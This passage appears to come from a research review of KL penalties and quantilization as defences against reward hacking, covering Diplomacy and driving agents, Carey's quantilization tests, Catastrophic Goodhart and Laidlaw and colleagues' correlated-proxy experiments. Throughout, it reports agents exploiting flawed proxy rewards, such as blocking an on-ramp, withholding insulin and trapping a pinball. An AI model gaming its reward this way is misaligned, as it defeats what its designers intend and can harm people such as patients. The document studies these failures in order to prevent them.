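There is one hint that the penalty suppressed exploits. AlphaStar's interface let it do things people can't easily do, such as selecting any group of units anywhere on the map. Vinyals and colleagues write that it didn't seem to take advantage of this, and they credit the human data. Their evidence is the opinion of a professional player who co-wrote the paper, and no experiment removed the penalty to see whether the behavior changed. They relied on a fixed limit on AlphaStar's rate of actions to prevent the more obvious advantage,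 superhuman speed.

### Diplomacy: conventions that only copies share

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can support another player's unit, and players need such help to get far, although only one of them can win. In the no-press version they can't talk, so an order to support a neighbor also serves as a signal. When a game ends without a winner, a common scoring rule gives each player a share proportional to the square of their number of centers.

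Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* why self-play is less reliable in Diplomacy than in chess. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, suitable self-play methods converge to a policy that doesn't lose on average against anyone. That guarantee doesn't hold when players need to cooperate, because a group can cooperate successfully under many different conventions, and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that invented their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

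*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play, became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, a single DORA among agents trained on human data did no better than average, while a single human-data agent among DORAs lost by a wide margin. DORA's average result was therefore not simply due to weak play, since both kinds of agent did better among players trained the same way.

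*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, by Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), introduced a remedy called piKL, which applies the penalty while the agent is choosing a move. On each turn, a network trained on human games suggests up to 30 likely actions for every player, and a second network estimates how good the resulting positions would be. The program then adjusts all the players' policies repeatedly, each in response to the others. Player i tries to maximize

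uᵢ(π) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the estimated value of the position, τᵢ the human-imitating policy and λ the coefficient. As the search goes on, a player's policy approaches the first section's formula for the best policy under a penalty, with the reward replaced by an action's average value against the other six players' moves.

With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six imitators. With a weaker penalty, λ at 0.001, it predicted human moves better than the same search without a penalty and scored about 5% higher. In chess and Go, search with a human prior also predicted people's moves better than imitation alone, so it is useful for building programs that play like people even in games without cooperation. The direction of the divergence differed between the two methods, but Jacob and colleagues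 didn't find the choice critical.

Bakhtin and colleagues then used this kind of search inside self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. They gave the simulated players different values of λ, so that some stuck closely to human habits and others departed from them more freely. At test time, the agent modeled the other players as coming from this mixture and chose its own move with a low λ. The penalty kept the agent's own moves fairly human and gave it training partners that behaved more like people.

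### Diplomacy against people

The main test was a tournament of 200 anonymous games with 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Bakhtin and colleagues also tested their agents against a mix of other programs, many of them designed to stay close to human play. In either setting, an average player would score about 14%.

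| Agent | Training | Score with people | Score with other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the penalty | 27% ± 4 | 28% ± 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker penalty for some players | 26% ± 4 | 29% ± 1 |
| BRBot | No penalty on the agent, but its partners imitate people | 23% ± 4 | 18% ± 1 |
| DNVI | Self-play from a human-imitating start, no penalty | Not tested | 15% ± 1 |
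| DORA | Self-play from a random start, no penalty | 13% ± 3 | 13% ± 1 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games. The comparison with BRBot is more informative because BRBot trained against imitations of people without any penalty on its own behavior. In the human tournament, BRBot scored far closer to Diplodocus than to DORA, so much of Diplodocus's advantage over DORA may have come from training with realistic partners. The uncertainties are large, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament alone doesn't clearly separate BRBot from Diplodocus. In games against other programs, penalizing the agent's own behavior as well made a clear difference.

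Starting from human play isn't enough to keep a policy close to it. DNVI began with a network trained to imitate people, but its moves became less human as self-play continued. This resembles forgetting, but DORA, which never learned to imitate people, ended up with a similar problem, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. They criticized DORA for attacking too many neighbors at once and misjudging how people would respond. One noted that it failed to allow for vindictiveness. Self-play naturally leaves this gap, because a copy that always calculates its best move has no reason to take revenge. All three named a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed on which version, however, and one called Diplodocus-Low very weak.

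### Driving: collisions with and without the penalty

Traffic also depends on conventions. Jacob and colleagues mention a four-way stop, where a self-driving car needs to follow the rule human drivers use, even if it has found another rule that works just as well with copies of itself.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars on short traffic scenes recorded on real roads. A car received 1 point for reaching its destination in time and nothing otherwise. Leaving the road or hitting another vehicle removed it from the scene. They deliberately left traffic rules and safe distances out of the reward, to see whether a penalty toward human driving could supply them. Each update minimized

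(1 − λ) · L + λ · KL(τ ‖ π)

where L is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, τ a policy cloned from just 30 minutes of human driving, and λ was 0.06. This is the forward direction, measured in the states that the car visits.

When copies drove together in 10,000 new scenes, the penalty made little difference. Cars reached their destinations 87% of the time with it and 86% without it, and collision rates were 6% and 9%. The difference was much larger when one trained car drove among replays of recorded human drivers. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also trained some cars among such replays, so the effect of the penalty can be compared with that of more realistic training partners. All the figures below come from tests among human replays in new scenes.

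| Training partners | Penalty | Reached destination | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | No | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Copies | Yes | 76% | 9% | 15% |
| Human replays | No | 72% | 10% | 20% |
| Human replays | Yes | 73% | 12% | 11% |
| None (cloned policy) | None | 44% | 19% | 14% |

The third row is the closest to a true-reward control, because those cars trained without the penalty in the setting where they were tested. If unfamiliar partners had been the only problem, they should have done as well as the cars in the second row. They collided less than cars trained with copies, but still more than cars trained with the penalty. So the penalty probably also added caution that the reward didn't encourage. It also carried over some of the cloned policy's faults. That policy often ran off the road, and the penalized cars did so slightly more often than the others.

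Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured human-likeness separately, by comparing each car's position over time, acceleration and steering with the recorded driver's. In the training scenes, the penalty reduced the average position error from 1.32 to 0.54 and the speed error from 5.07 to 1.82. These measures are a little circular, since the penalty directly rewards resemblance to human actions.

The collision test has a related weakness. Replayed cars follow their recorded paths whatever happens around them. Those cars were moving around a human driver, so a car that stays near that driver's position at each moment will avoid most of them without reacting. A car that arrives early may hit a replayed car whose driver would have braked in reality. Part of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from keeping the car on the recorded schedule. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that replays are an imperfect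 substitute for human drivers.

### Later driving agents and the incentive to rush

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), repeats the experiment with about 140 times as much simulated driving. The policy now loses a point for a collision or for leaving the road. It starts from random weights, so the penalty for departing from human driving can't be protecting skills it had before reinforcement learning.

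| Measure | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trips among human replays completed without a collision or leaving the road | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Collisions caused by the trained car | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Average length of an episode | 38 steps | 64 steps |
| Collisions with a speed change above 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The first four rows use a reference trained on 30 minutes of human driving. With a reference trained on only ten minutes, the car was in more collisions of all kinds than with no penalty, 3.9% against 2.7%. Training the reference on more than 30 minutes didn't improve the realism score, which compares simulated traffic with recordings on features such as speed and distance from other cars.

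With the penalty, cars left more space and yielded at intersections, whereas without it they squeezed through narrow gaps and drove very fast. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the speed to discounting, which makes an early arrival worth more than a later one. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *SPACeR*. Most simulators reward a car only when it reaches its destination and then remove it from the scene, so it has no incentive to arrive at a sensible speed.

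Chang and colleagues penalized departure from a much larger model of human traffic, this time measuring the departure in the reverse direction, and added a reward for actions that the model considered likely. The realism score was 0.710 for self-play without human data, 0.716 with a penalty toward a small amount of human driving, and 0.741 with their method. The difference between the first two scores is within the uncertainty, so the earlier approach did little for realism on this benchmark. Cars with the large model as a reference did just as well without a reward for reaching the destination, so the designers could remove this incentive to rush as well as restrain its effects.

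High realism doesn't guarantee safe driving. The most realistic model that Cornelisse and colleagues tested, which learned mainly by imitation, scored 0.755 for realism but caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes, more than twice the rate of the penalized self-play cars. In the 200 hardest scenes, the self-play cars caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time. All of these tests were in simulation, so they don't measure how well the cars would drive among humans on real roads.

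### Is an alien convention a reward exploit?

Cornelisse and colleagues call habits like these "alien" and attribute them to an underspecified reward, one that many different behaviors can satisfy. The habits are arguably reward exploits. If the true reward is success with people, an agent that scores well with its copies but badly with people has a high proxy reward and a low true reward, as it would with an exploit.

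In Diplomacy, though, DORA's failure came from its training partners. The scoring rule was sound, since the same rule gave DORA a low score when its opponents were people, so a better reward function would not have helped. Better partners did help BRBot. This makes the failure more like the mathematics model's overfitting in the first section.

One way to tell unrepresentative training partners from a faulty reward is to apply the same reward function to games or trips with people. If the score drops, the partners were unrepresentative, and if it stays high while the behavior is still unacceptable, the reward is at fault. By this test, DORA had learned a convention that human players don't share. The fast cars of 2026 look more like a reward exploit, because they completed 96.7% of their trips among human replays, almost the same share as the penalized cars, while driving in a way that nobody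 would want on a real road. The 2024 cars had both problems, since their success rate dropped from 86% among copies of themselves to 67% among human replays, and their reward omitted much of what makes driving safe.

The distinction affects how strong the penalty has to be. An exploit earns more reward than honest behavior, so the penalty has to outweigh the difference. But two conventions may earn the same reward. Suppose two cars meet at a crossing, each earns 1 point if exactly one of them yields, and human drivers yield to the car on their right 99% of the time. While the trained cars choose at random, either rule earns half a point on average, so even a tiny penalty favors the human rule.

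Once the copies have settled on yielding to the left 99% of the time, the same penalty may be too weak to change their behavior. With a reverse penalty and a coefficient of 0.06, a car that switched to the human rule on its own would reduce its penalty by about 0.27 but lose about 0.96 in reward. The coefficient would have to exceed roughly 0.21 to make switching worthwhile. A weak penalty can therefore steer self-play toward human conventions if applied from the start, but it may do little if added after the copies have settled on a different convention.

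## Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball: imitation of the best demonstrations against known exploits

Few of the experiments so far began with a reward that the researchers knew to be flawed. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) chose three games in which an agent could earn a high proxy reward in a way the designer did not want. Carey used recordings of people playing these games to test quantilization, which ranks the demonstrations by proxy reward and imitates only the best. Quantilization keeps the agent close to human behavior, as a KL penalty does, but it involves no reinforcement learning, so forgetting during reinforcement learning can't affect the result.

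### Imitating the top fraction

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed quantilization for agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about. A q-quantilizer sorts the demonstrations by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. If q is 1, it imitates the demonstrators, and as q approaches 0, it picks the demonstration with the highest proxy reward.

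Suppose a behavior a makes up a share D(a) of the demonstrations. If it falls inside the top fraction, choosing at random from that fraction multiplies its probability by 1/q. If it falls outside, its probability drops to zero, and if it lies on the boundary, it gets whatever probability is left over, which is no more than the full multiple. So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) always satisfies

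Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

A behavior found in 1% of the demonstrations can therefore make up at most 10% of what a 0.1-quantilizer does, however much reward it earns. But exploits tend to rank near the top, so they often reach this limit. If 10% of the demonstrators used the highest-scoring exploit, a 0.1-quantilizer would use only that exploit.

The bound leads to a guarantee about true reward. Carey writes the true reward as R + I, where R is the proxy reward and I is the part the designer left unstated, which is negative for an exploit. The guarantee assumes that I averages at least −k over the demonstrations, so the demonstrators mostly respect what the designer forgot to write down. It also assumes that I never exceeds some number c. Then

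E_Q[R + I] ≥ E_Q[R] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q

If c is 0, the unstated part can only subtract from the reward. In the worst case, all of the demonstrations' losses are in the top fraction, where they are 1/q times as concentrated, which gives the term k/q. If c is above 0, unstated benefits in the discarded demonstrations may have been offsetting larger losses in the remaining ones, and the last term allows for this. With q at 0.1 and k at 1, the unstated part lowers the quantilizer's reward by at most 10 points if c is 0 and at most 19 if c is 1.

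Without an upper limit on I, those offsetting benefits could be any size, and the guarantee disappears. Carey shows that imitating all the demonstrations is then the only strategy with a guarantee. With a lower limit on I but no upper one, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimization or pure imitation.

Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work. One reason is that an agent that quantilizes each decision separately can multiply a behavior's probability by 1/q every time, so ten decisions at q = 0.1 can make a sequence ten billion times as likely as it was before quantilizing. Carey avoids this compounding within a game by ranking whole episodes.

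### Three games with known exploits

In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line on the right. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and Video Pinball is an Atari game.

| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploit | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step until it finishes | Staying on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
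| Hopper | Average forward lean at the ankle | Length of the episode plus distance traveled | Leaning forward and falling over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus λ times the share of time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapping the ball between those bumpers and nudging the table to keep it there | 380 |

The proxy rewards are flawed in different ways. Reaching the finish line in Mountain Car ends the episode, so a car that finishes earns no more proxy reward. Leaning forward is a reasonable proxy for how well a robot hops, and it correlated with better performance among the human players, but it stops helping when the robot topples. The pinball trick is a legitimate way to score, but Carey assumes the designer dislikes it. Carey sets the strength of that dislike with the number λ, so the size of the true-reward loss depends partly on this choice.

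Carey played all the Mountain Car demonstrations by hand. For Hopper, Carey and a student volunteer recorded about four hours of play, using six keys to control three joints. Their individual totals add up to 3,735 episodes, 100 fewer than the paper's overall figure. The pinball games came from a public dataset of human Atari play.

For each game, Carey compared quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy reward. The imitator and the quantilizers used ordinary behavior cloning and differed only in which episodes they learned from.

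### What happened with each method

The reinforcement learning agent exploited the proxy in all three games, earning a high proxy reward but a low true reward. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the agent in every game, averaged over five training runs.

Carey also had something close to a true-reward control for Mountain Car. The agent used SARSA, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, because it performed well when trained on the true reward, so its failure on the proxy came from the proxy. A deep Q-learning agent got stuck even with the true reward, so its failure on the proxy would have revealed little about exploits. Carey gives no figures for this control and reports no control for the other two games, but falling over in Hopper and trapping the ball in Video Pinball are hard to mistake for a lost skill.

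Quantilization looks less favorable when compared with plain imitation. Only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat the imitator. Larger values of q made little difference there, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey describes the methods as using q from 0.125 to 0.5, but reports results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the one clear success used a value far below the stated range.

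This pattern doesn't match the theory. Video Pinball is the only one of the three games that meets the condition for the guarantee, because the unstated part of its reward can never be positive. Carey expected quantilization to do best there, but it did best in Hopper, where it had no guarantee. This is probably because leaning forward went with good hopping among the human players, so the episodes with the most lean were also better ones. Quantilization benefited from the amounts of lean for which the proxy was informative and never reached those at which the robot falls over.

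The guarantee also assumes an ideal quantilizer, which a trained network only approximates. In Hopper, the players could push each joint fully one way, fully the other way, or not at all. The cloned network predicted a probability for each choice and then applied the weighted average of the pushes, which could be a gentle push that no player made.

A shortage of data could explain the losses to imitation. The top 1% amounts to about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. *Decision Transformer* (2021) tested the same recipe but ranked episodes by the true reward, so no exploit was possible. On a Hopper dataset of mixed quality, cloning the top 10% raised the score from 27.6 to 70.6, where 100 is expert play. On the Atari game Breakout, using only 1% of the available data, cloning the top 10% lowered the score from 138.9 to 28.5. *Real World Offline Reinforcement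 Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) found no benefit from discarding weaker episodes on real robots. On the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it, cloning the best half scored 0.72, against 0.82 for cloning everything, though the results varied widely. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) explains that low-scoring episodes can contain useful information about how to act, which this kind of selection discards.

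Carey's results are therefore good evidence that staying close to demonstrations can prevent exploits, and forgetting during reinforcement learning cannot explain them. They are weaker evidence for quantilization itself, because plain imitation also avoided the low true reward in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, and did slightly better. The results also don't show what a KL penalty would have done. Testing that would require a fourth agent that starts from the cloned policy and then trains on the flawed reward with a penalty for departing from that policy.

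### Do KL penalties lack the guarantee?

As far as Carey knew, all earlier methods for combining imitation with reinforcement learning maximized a weighted sum of the reward and an imitation objective. Reward minus a KL penalty is one such sum. Carey argues on theoretical grounds that these methods can incur arbitrarily severe losses when the reward is wrong, because the demonstrations put no limit on the unstated part of the reward for an action that no demonstrator took. Where actions vary continuously, each exact action has probability zero in the demonstrations, so any method that settles on a single best action is exposed to such losses.

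In this form, the argument doesn't apply to the optimal policy under a reverse KL penalty, because that policy spreads its probability over many actions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an outcome that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL distance from it. A forward KL penalty can still leave probability on such outcomes, so the argument does apply to the kind used for VPT and for Cornelisse and Vinitsky's cars.

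Even the reverse direction protects less than it seems to, because a cloned network rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, since it can't rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely.

The two methods differ more in how they respond to the size of the reward. The table gives the probability of the exploit under each method for the first section's example, where honest behavior earns 1 point and idling earns nothing.

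| Exploit's probability in the reference | Exploit's proxy reward | Reverse KL penalty, coefficient 1 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 0.8% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 30 | Nearly 100% | 1% |
| 5% | 3 | 28.7% | 50% |

The size of the exploit's reward doesn't affect the quantilizer, but the KL penalty fails to prevent the exploit once that reward is large enough. The KL penalty works better than the quantilizer when the exploit is common and its reward is only moderate.

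If the proxy reward has a fixed range, the KL-penalized optimum satisfies a bound like the quantilizer's, in that no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(range/β), where β is the penalty coefficient. With a range of 3 and β = 1, the factor is about 20, comparable to a quantilizer with q = 0.05. With β = 0.25, it is about 160,000, which makes the bound useless for most purposes.

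A KL penalty also has a worst-case guarantee of its own. A commenter on *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty is the best strategy for a different worst-case problem, so the question is which worst case better describes the errors designers actually face. A standard inequality for KL divergence shows the difference. For any policy π,

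E_π[R + I] ≥ E_π[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − β · log E_π₀[exp(−I/β)]

This requires no upper limit on I. But where the quantilizer's guarantee depends on the average loss in the demonstrations, the last term here depends on an exponential average, in which one rare, large error can outweigh everything else. In the example, with a coefficient of 1 and an exploit that has no true reward, the last term is about 0.02 when the exploit earns 3 points and about 23 when it earns 30. The corresponding term for a 0.1-quantilizer, k/q, rises only from 0.03 to 0.3. (The next section describes a guarantee based on another measure, the chi-squared divergence.)

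*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the extreme case where errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are not especially rare. It proves that some policies then earn arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL distance from the reference, with no more true reward than the reference. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but occasionally produces something with an enormous, mistaken reward. The proof doesn't show that training will find such policies, and a bounded reward prevents the problem. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty can raise true reward without limit.

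Quantilization doesn't solve this problem either. Kwa and colleagues analyze an agent that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, essentially a quantilizer. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the reference's level, because nearly all the actions above the threshold are there because of those errors.

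When Cohen and colleagues trained a language model with a fixed KL penalty, the penalty had almost no effect once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this also kept the agent from learning, so they switched to a hard limit on the total divergence in each episode.

### Related tests in a grid and on robots

An earlier experiment in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) allows a rough comparison between quantilization and a rule resembling a KL penalty. Agents moved around a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 points per step. One more tile appeared to be worth 1 point but had a true reward of zero. The quantilizer used no demonstrations. It explored the grid, picked one at random from the tiles whose apparent reward was above a threshold, and stayed on it. The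 table gives the average true reward per step over 100 runs.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Softmax Q-learning makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its estimated value. This is roughly the first section's formula, applied one step at a time, with a reference policy that moves at random. It did much worse than the quantilizer, probably because it chose among actions rather than destinations. If many routes lead to the flawed tile, randomizing the route doesn't keep the agent away from it. But Everitt and colleagues tried only one softmax setting, and a random reference policy contains no human judgment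 about which tiles to avoid.

The quantilizer did well only when good tiles outnumbered the flawed one. With a single goal tile, choosing it and the flawed tile equally often would earn 0.45 on average. The quantilizer earned far less than that at the higher thresholds, so it evidently did not choose them equally often.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a close relative of quantilization on robots. The robots draw N candidate actions from a pretrained policy, score each for safety and progress, and carry out the best. This can make an action at most N times as likely as it was under the original policy, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. As N grew, the robots increasingly chose actions whose predicted scores were too high. With 75 candidates, the researchers tried spreading the choice over several high-scoring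 actions instead of always taking the best one. At the better settings, the robots completed tasks safely about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than under the original policy, which did so 43.8% of the time. Spreading the choice too widely lost most of that gain.

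## Traffic, pandemic and insulin control: the penalty against misspecified rewards

Carey didn't test an agent with a KL penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used one while training cloned policies on flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment. It also trained agents without a penalty, some on the proxy reward and some on the true reward. The agents trained on the true reward provide a control that the Minecraft and NetHack studies lack. The experiment is also a more direct test of whether the penalty suppresses exploits than any of the game experiments.

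### Four tasks with flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) adapted the first three tasks below from existing simulators to study how an agent's capabilities affect its reward exploits. The fourth task comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 set of small test environments.

| Task | What the agent controls | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploit |
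|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration of some of the cars where an on-ramp joins a highway | High average speed | Short average commute | Stopping on the on-ramp |
| Pandemic | Severity of lockdown rules | Few infections and mild rules | The same, plus low political cost | Strict rules when few people are infected |
| Insulin | Doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk | Giving too little insulin |
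| Gridworld | A robot that waters tomatoes | Watered tomatoes, plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | Standing in the sprinkler |

In the traffic task, cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp and have to slow down to let others merge. If a car parks on the ramp, the highway cars no longer have to slow down, so the average speed rises, but the drivers stuck behind the parked car never finish their commute. Pan and colleagues found that small networks trained to maximize average speed learned to merge, while larger ones learned to block the ramp. They tested nine flawed rewards. Five led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly as the network grew. A designer who tests a reward with a weak agent may therefore miss its flaw.

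Whether a behavior counts as an exploit depends on which reward the researchers call true. In the pandemic task, the larger networks tightened the rules early, which kept both hospital use and the average severity of the rules low. This seems like good policy if one ignores the political cost of restricting people who see no sign of an outbreak. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward, so their agent erred by prescribing more insulin than a poor patient would choose to pay for. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards. The choice hardly matters for testing the penalty, as long as the agent trains on one measure and the researchers judge it by the other.

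### Defining a proxy and reward hacking

A flawed reward still has to resemble the true one in some way, or nobody would have chosen it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that designers imagine ordinary behavior and pick a reward that tracks their goal under that behavior. Among ordinary drivers, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They therefore define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy:

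r = E₀[ (R − R₀)/σ_R · (T − T₀)/σ_T ]

Here R and T are the proxy and true rewards for a single step. E₀ is an average over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, R₀ and T₀ are the averages of R and T under that policy, and σ_R and σ_T are the standard deviations. R is a correlated proxy if r is greater than zero. This definition excludes a reward that is the opposite of the true one, but it allows the two to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never reaches.

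The correlation depends on whose behavior one measures. In the traffic task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation among simulated drivers who behave like people, while Pan and colleagues found a negative one among agents during reinforcement learning.

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This threshold is practical, because a designer whose agent falls below it would have done better to keep the reference. But the term is often used differently. Because only true reward counts, the definition excludes an agent that exploits its proxy reward but still does better than the reference, and includes one that does worse merely because it has forgotten its skills. (They call a proxy *hackable* only if the best possible policy for it falls below the reference, which rules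 out forgetting.) Only the control runs can show whether an agent forgot its skills or exploited a flaw.

### What happened without the penalty

The table gives each agent's median true reward over five training runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, which in the first three tasks means closer to zero.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Gridworld |
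|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy reward, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy reward, best occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

In every task, unpenalized training ended far below the reference when it used the proxy reward, but above it when it used the true reward. This matches the first section's prediction for exploit suppression, because forgetting or unstable early updates should have damaged both kinds of run.

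An agent trained on the proxy could still lose a skill that the true reward would have maintained, much as VPT's agent stopped shearing sheep once only diamonds counted. But neglecting a skill wouldn't by itself raise the proxy reward, and the unpenalized agents had found ways to raise it. Laidlaw and colleagues plotted both rewards for the situations their agents reached, and the unpenalized agents had mostly found situations with high proxy reward and low true reward that the reference policy almost never visited.

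The agents' starting weights support the same conclusion. In the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, training began from the reference policy, so the agents had skills to lose. Laidlaw and colleagues don't list the gridworld among the tasks that began this way. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, repeated the experiments and started the gridworld agent from random weights. That agent had no pretrained skills to preserve, yet the penalty still kept it out of the sprinkler. Pan and colleagues' agents also seem to have started from random weights, and they still learned to block the on-ramp.

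Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that agents would optimize the proxy well and exploit it when there was no penalty. This is a sensible way to test a remedy, but the results therefore don't show how often unpenalized training goes wrong.

### Where the reference policies came from

Few of the reference policies learned from people.

- **Traffic:** a network cloned from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that approximates human driving.
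- **Pandemic:** a network cloned from a mixture of strategies that governments actually used and strategies written by hand.
- **Insulin:** a network cloned from an automatic controller that the simulator's designers had tuned.
- **Gridworld:** an agent trained on the true reward, which then takes a random action 10% of the time.

These sources probably contain little of the exploit. A driving formula doesn't make cars park on an on-ramp, and a well-tuned controller doesn't withhold insulin to save money. Demonstrations from people who respond to the same flawed incentives as the agent would be a harder test. The gridworld reference is a special case because making it required the true reward, which designers don't have in practice.

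### Preventing the collapse without improving much

An ordinary reverse KL penalty on actions prevented the collapse in all four tasks when its coefficient was high enough. The agent also did much better than the reference policy in traffic and slightly better in the gridworld. In the pandemic and insulin tasks, any gain was within the variation between runs, so using the reference policy without reinforcement learning would have worked about as well.

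The results for individual penalty coefficients show why. In the pandemic task, every coefficient up to 0.003 gave a true reward between −21 and −31, and every coefficient from 0.006 upward gave one between −12.2 and −12.4, about the same as the reference. No coefficient tested let the agent improve on the reference without also letting it exploit the proxy. In traffic, raising the coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.00025 changed the result from −45.7 to −1.33, an abrupt change that resembles the threshold in the first section's worked example. The insulin results changed more gradually, from about −600 with the weakest penalties to −73.4 with one of the strongest, but never rose meaningfully above the reference.

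Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficient by looking at the true reward. Someone without access to it would have to guess, and guessing too low is much worse than guessing too high. In traffic, a coefficient 40 times the best one still gave −2.11, slightly better than the reference, while one less than half the best gave −45.7. Some failures also don't show up in the medians. At coefficients of 0.006 and 0.012, the pandemic agents' median was about equal to the reference's, but the standard deviations were 11.8 and 9.3, so at least one run in each group must have gone badly wrong.

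### How small changes in action add up

The insulin agent chooses a dose every five minutes, making 5,760 decisions over 20 simulated days. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy whose doses are usually only slightly lower than the reference policy's. But the missing insulin accumulates, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty on actions measures only the small differences in dose, so it doesn't capture the harm to the patient.

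A simplified version of a construction in their proofs shows how this depends on the length of the task. An agent begins in a good state and can leave it for a bad one, from which it never returns. The reference policy leaves with a probability of 1% at each step, so it stays for 100 steps on average. A new policy leaves with a probability of 2% and stays for 50 on average. Its reverse KL divergence is about 0.004 per step, or about 0.20 in total before it leaves. If the task is ten times as long, with leaving probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the new policy stays for an average of 500 steps instead of 1,000, but the total divergence is still about 0.19.

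| Chance of leaving per step, reference → new policy | Good steps lost | Total KL on actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 2% | 50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% → 0.2% | 500 | 0.19 |

If the proxy gives 1 point for each step in the bad state, the reward for leaving early is ten times as large in the longer task, but the penalty is the same. A coefficient that was high enough for the short task will therefore be too low for the long one. Raising it tenfold would restore the balance, but it would also penalize every harmless change in the agent's behavior ten times as heavily. This is probably why the pandemic and insulin agents either exploited the proxy or kept their original behavior.

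Laidlaw and colleagues prove a more general result. For KL, chi-squared and a large family of related divergences, and for any increasing function applied to the penalty, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference. A penalty on actions therefore can't guarantee improvement in every task, though it can still work in a particular one, as the table shows.

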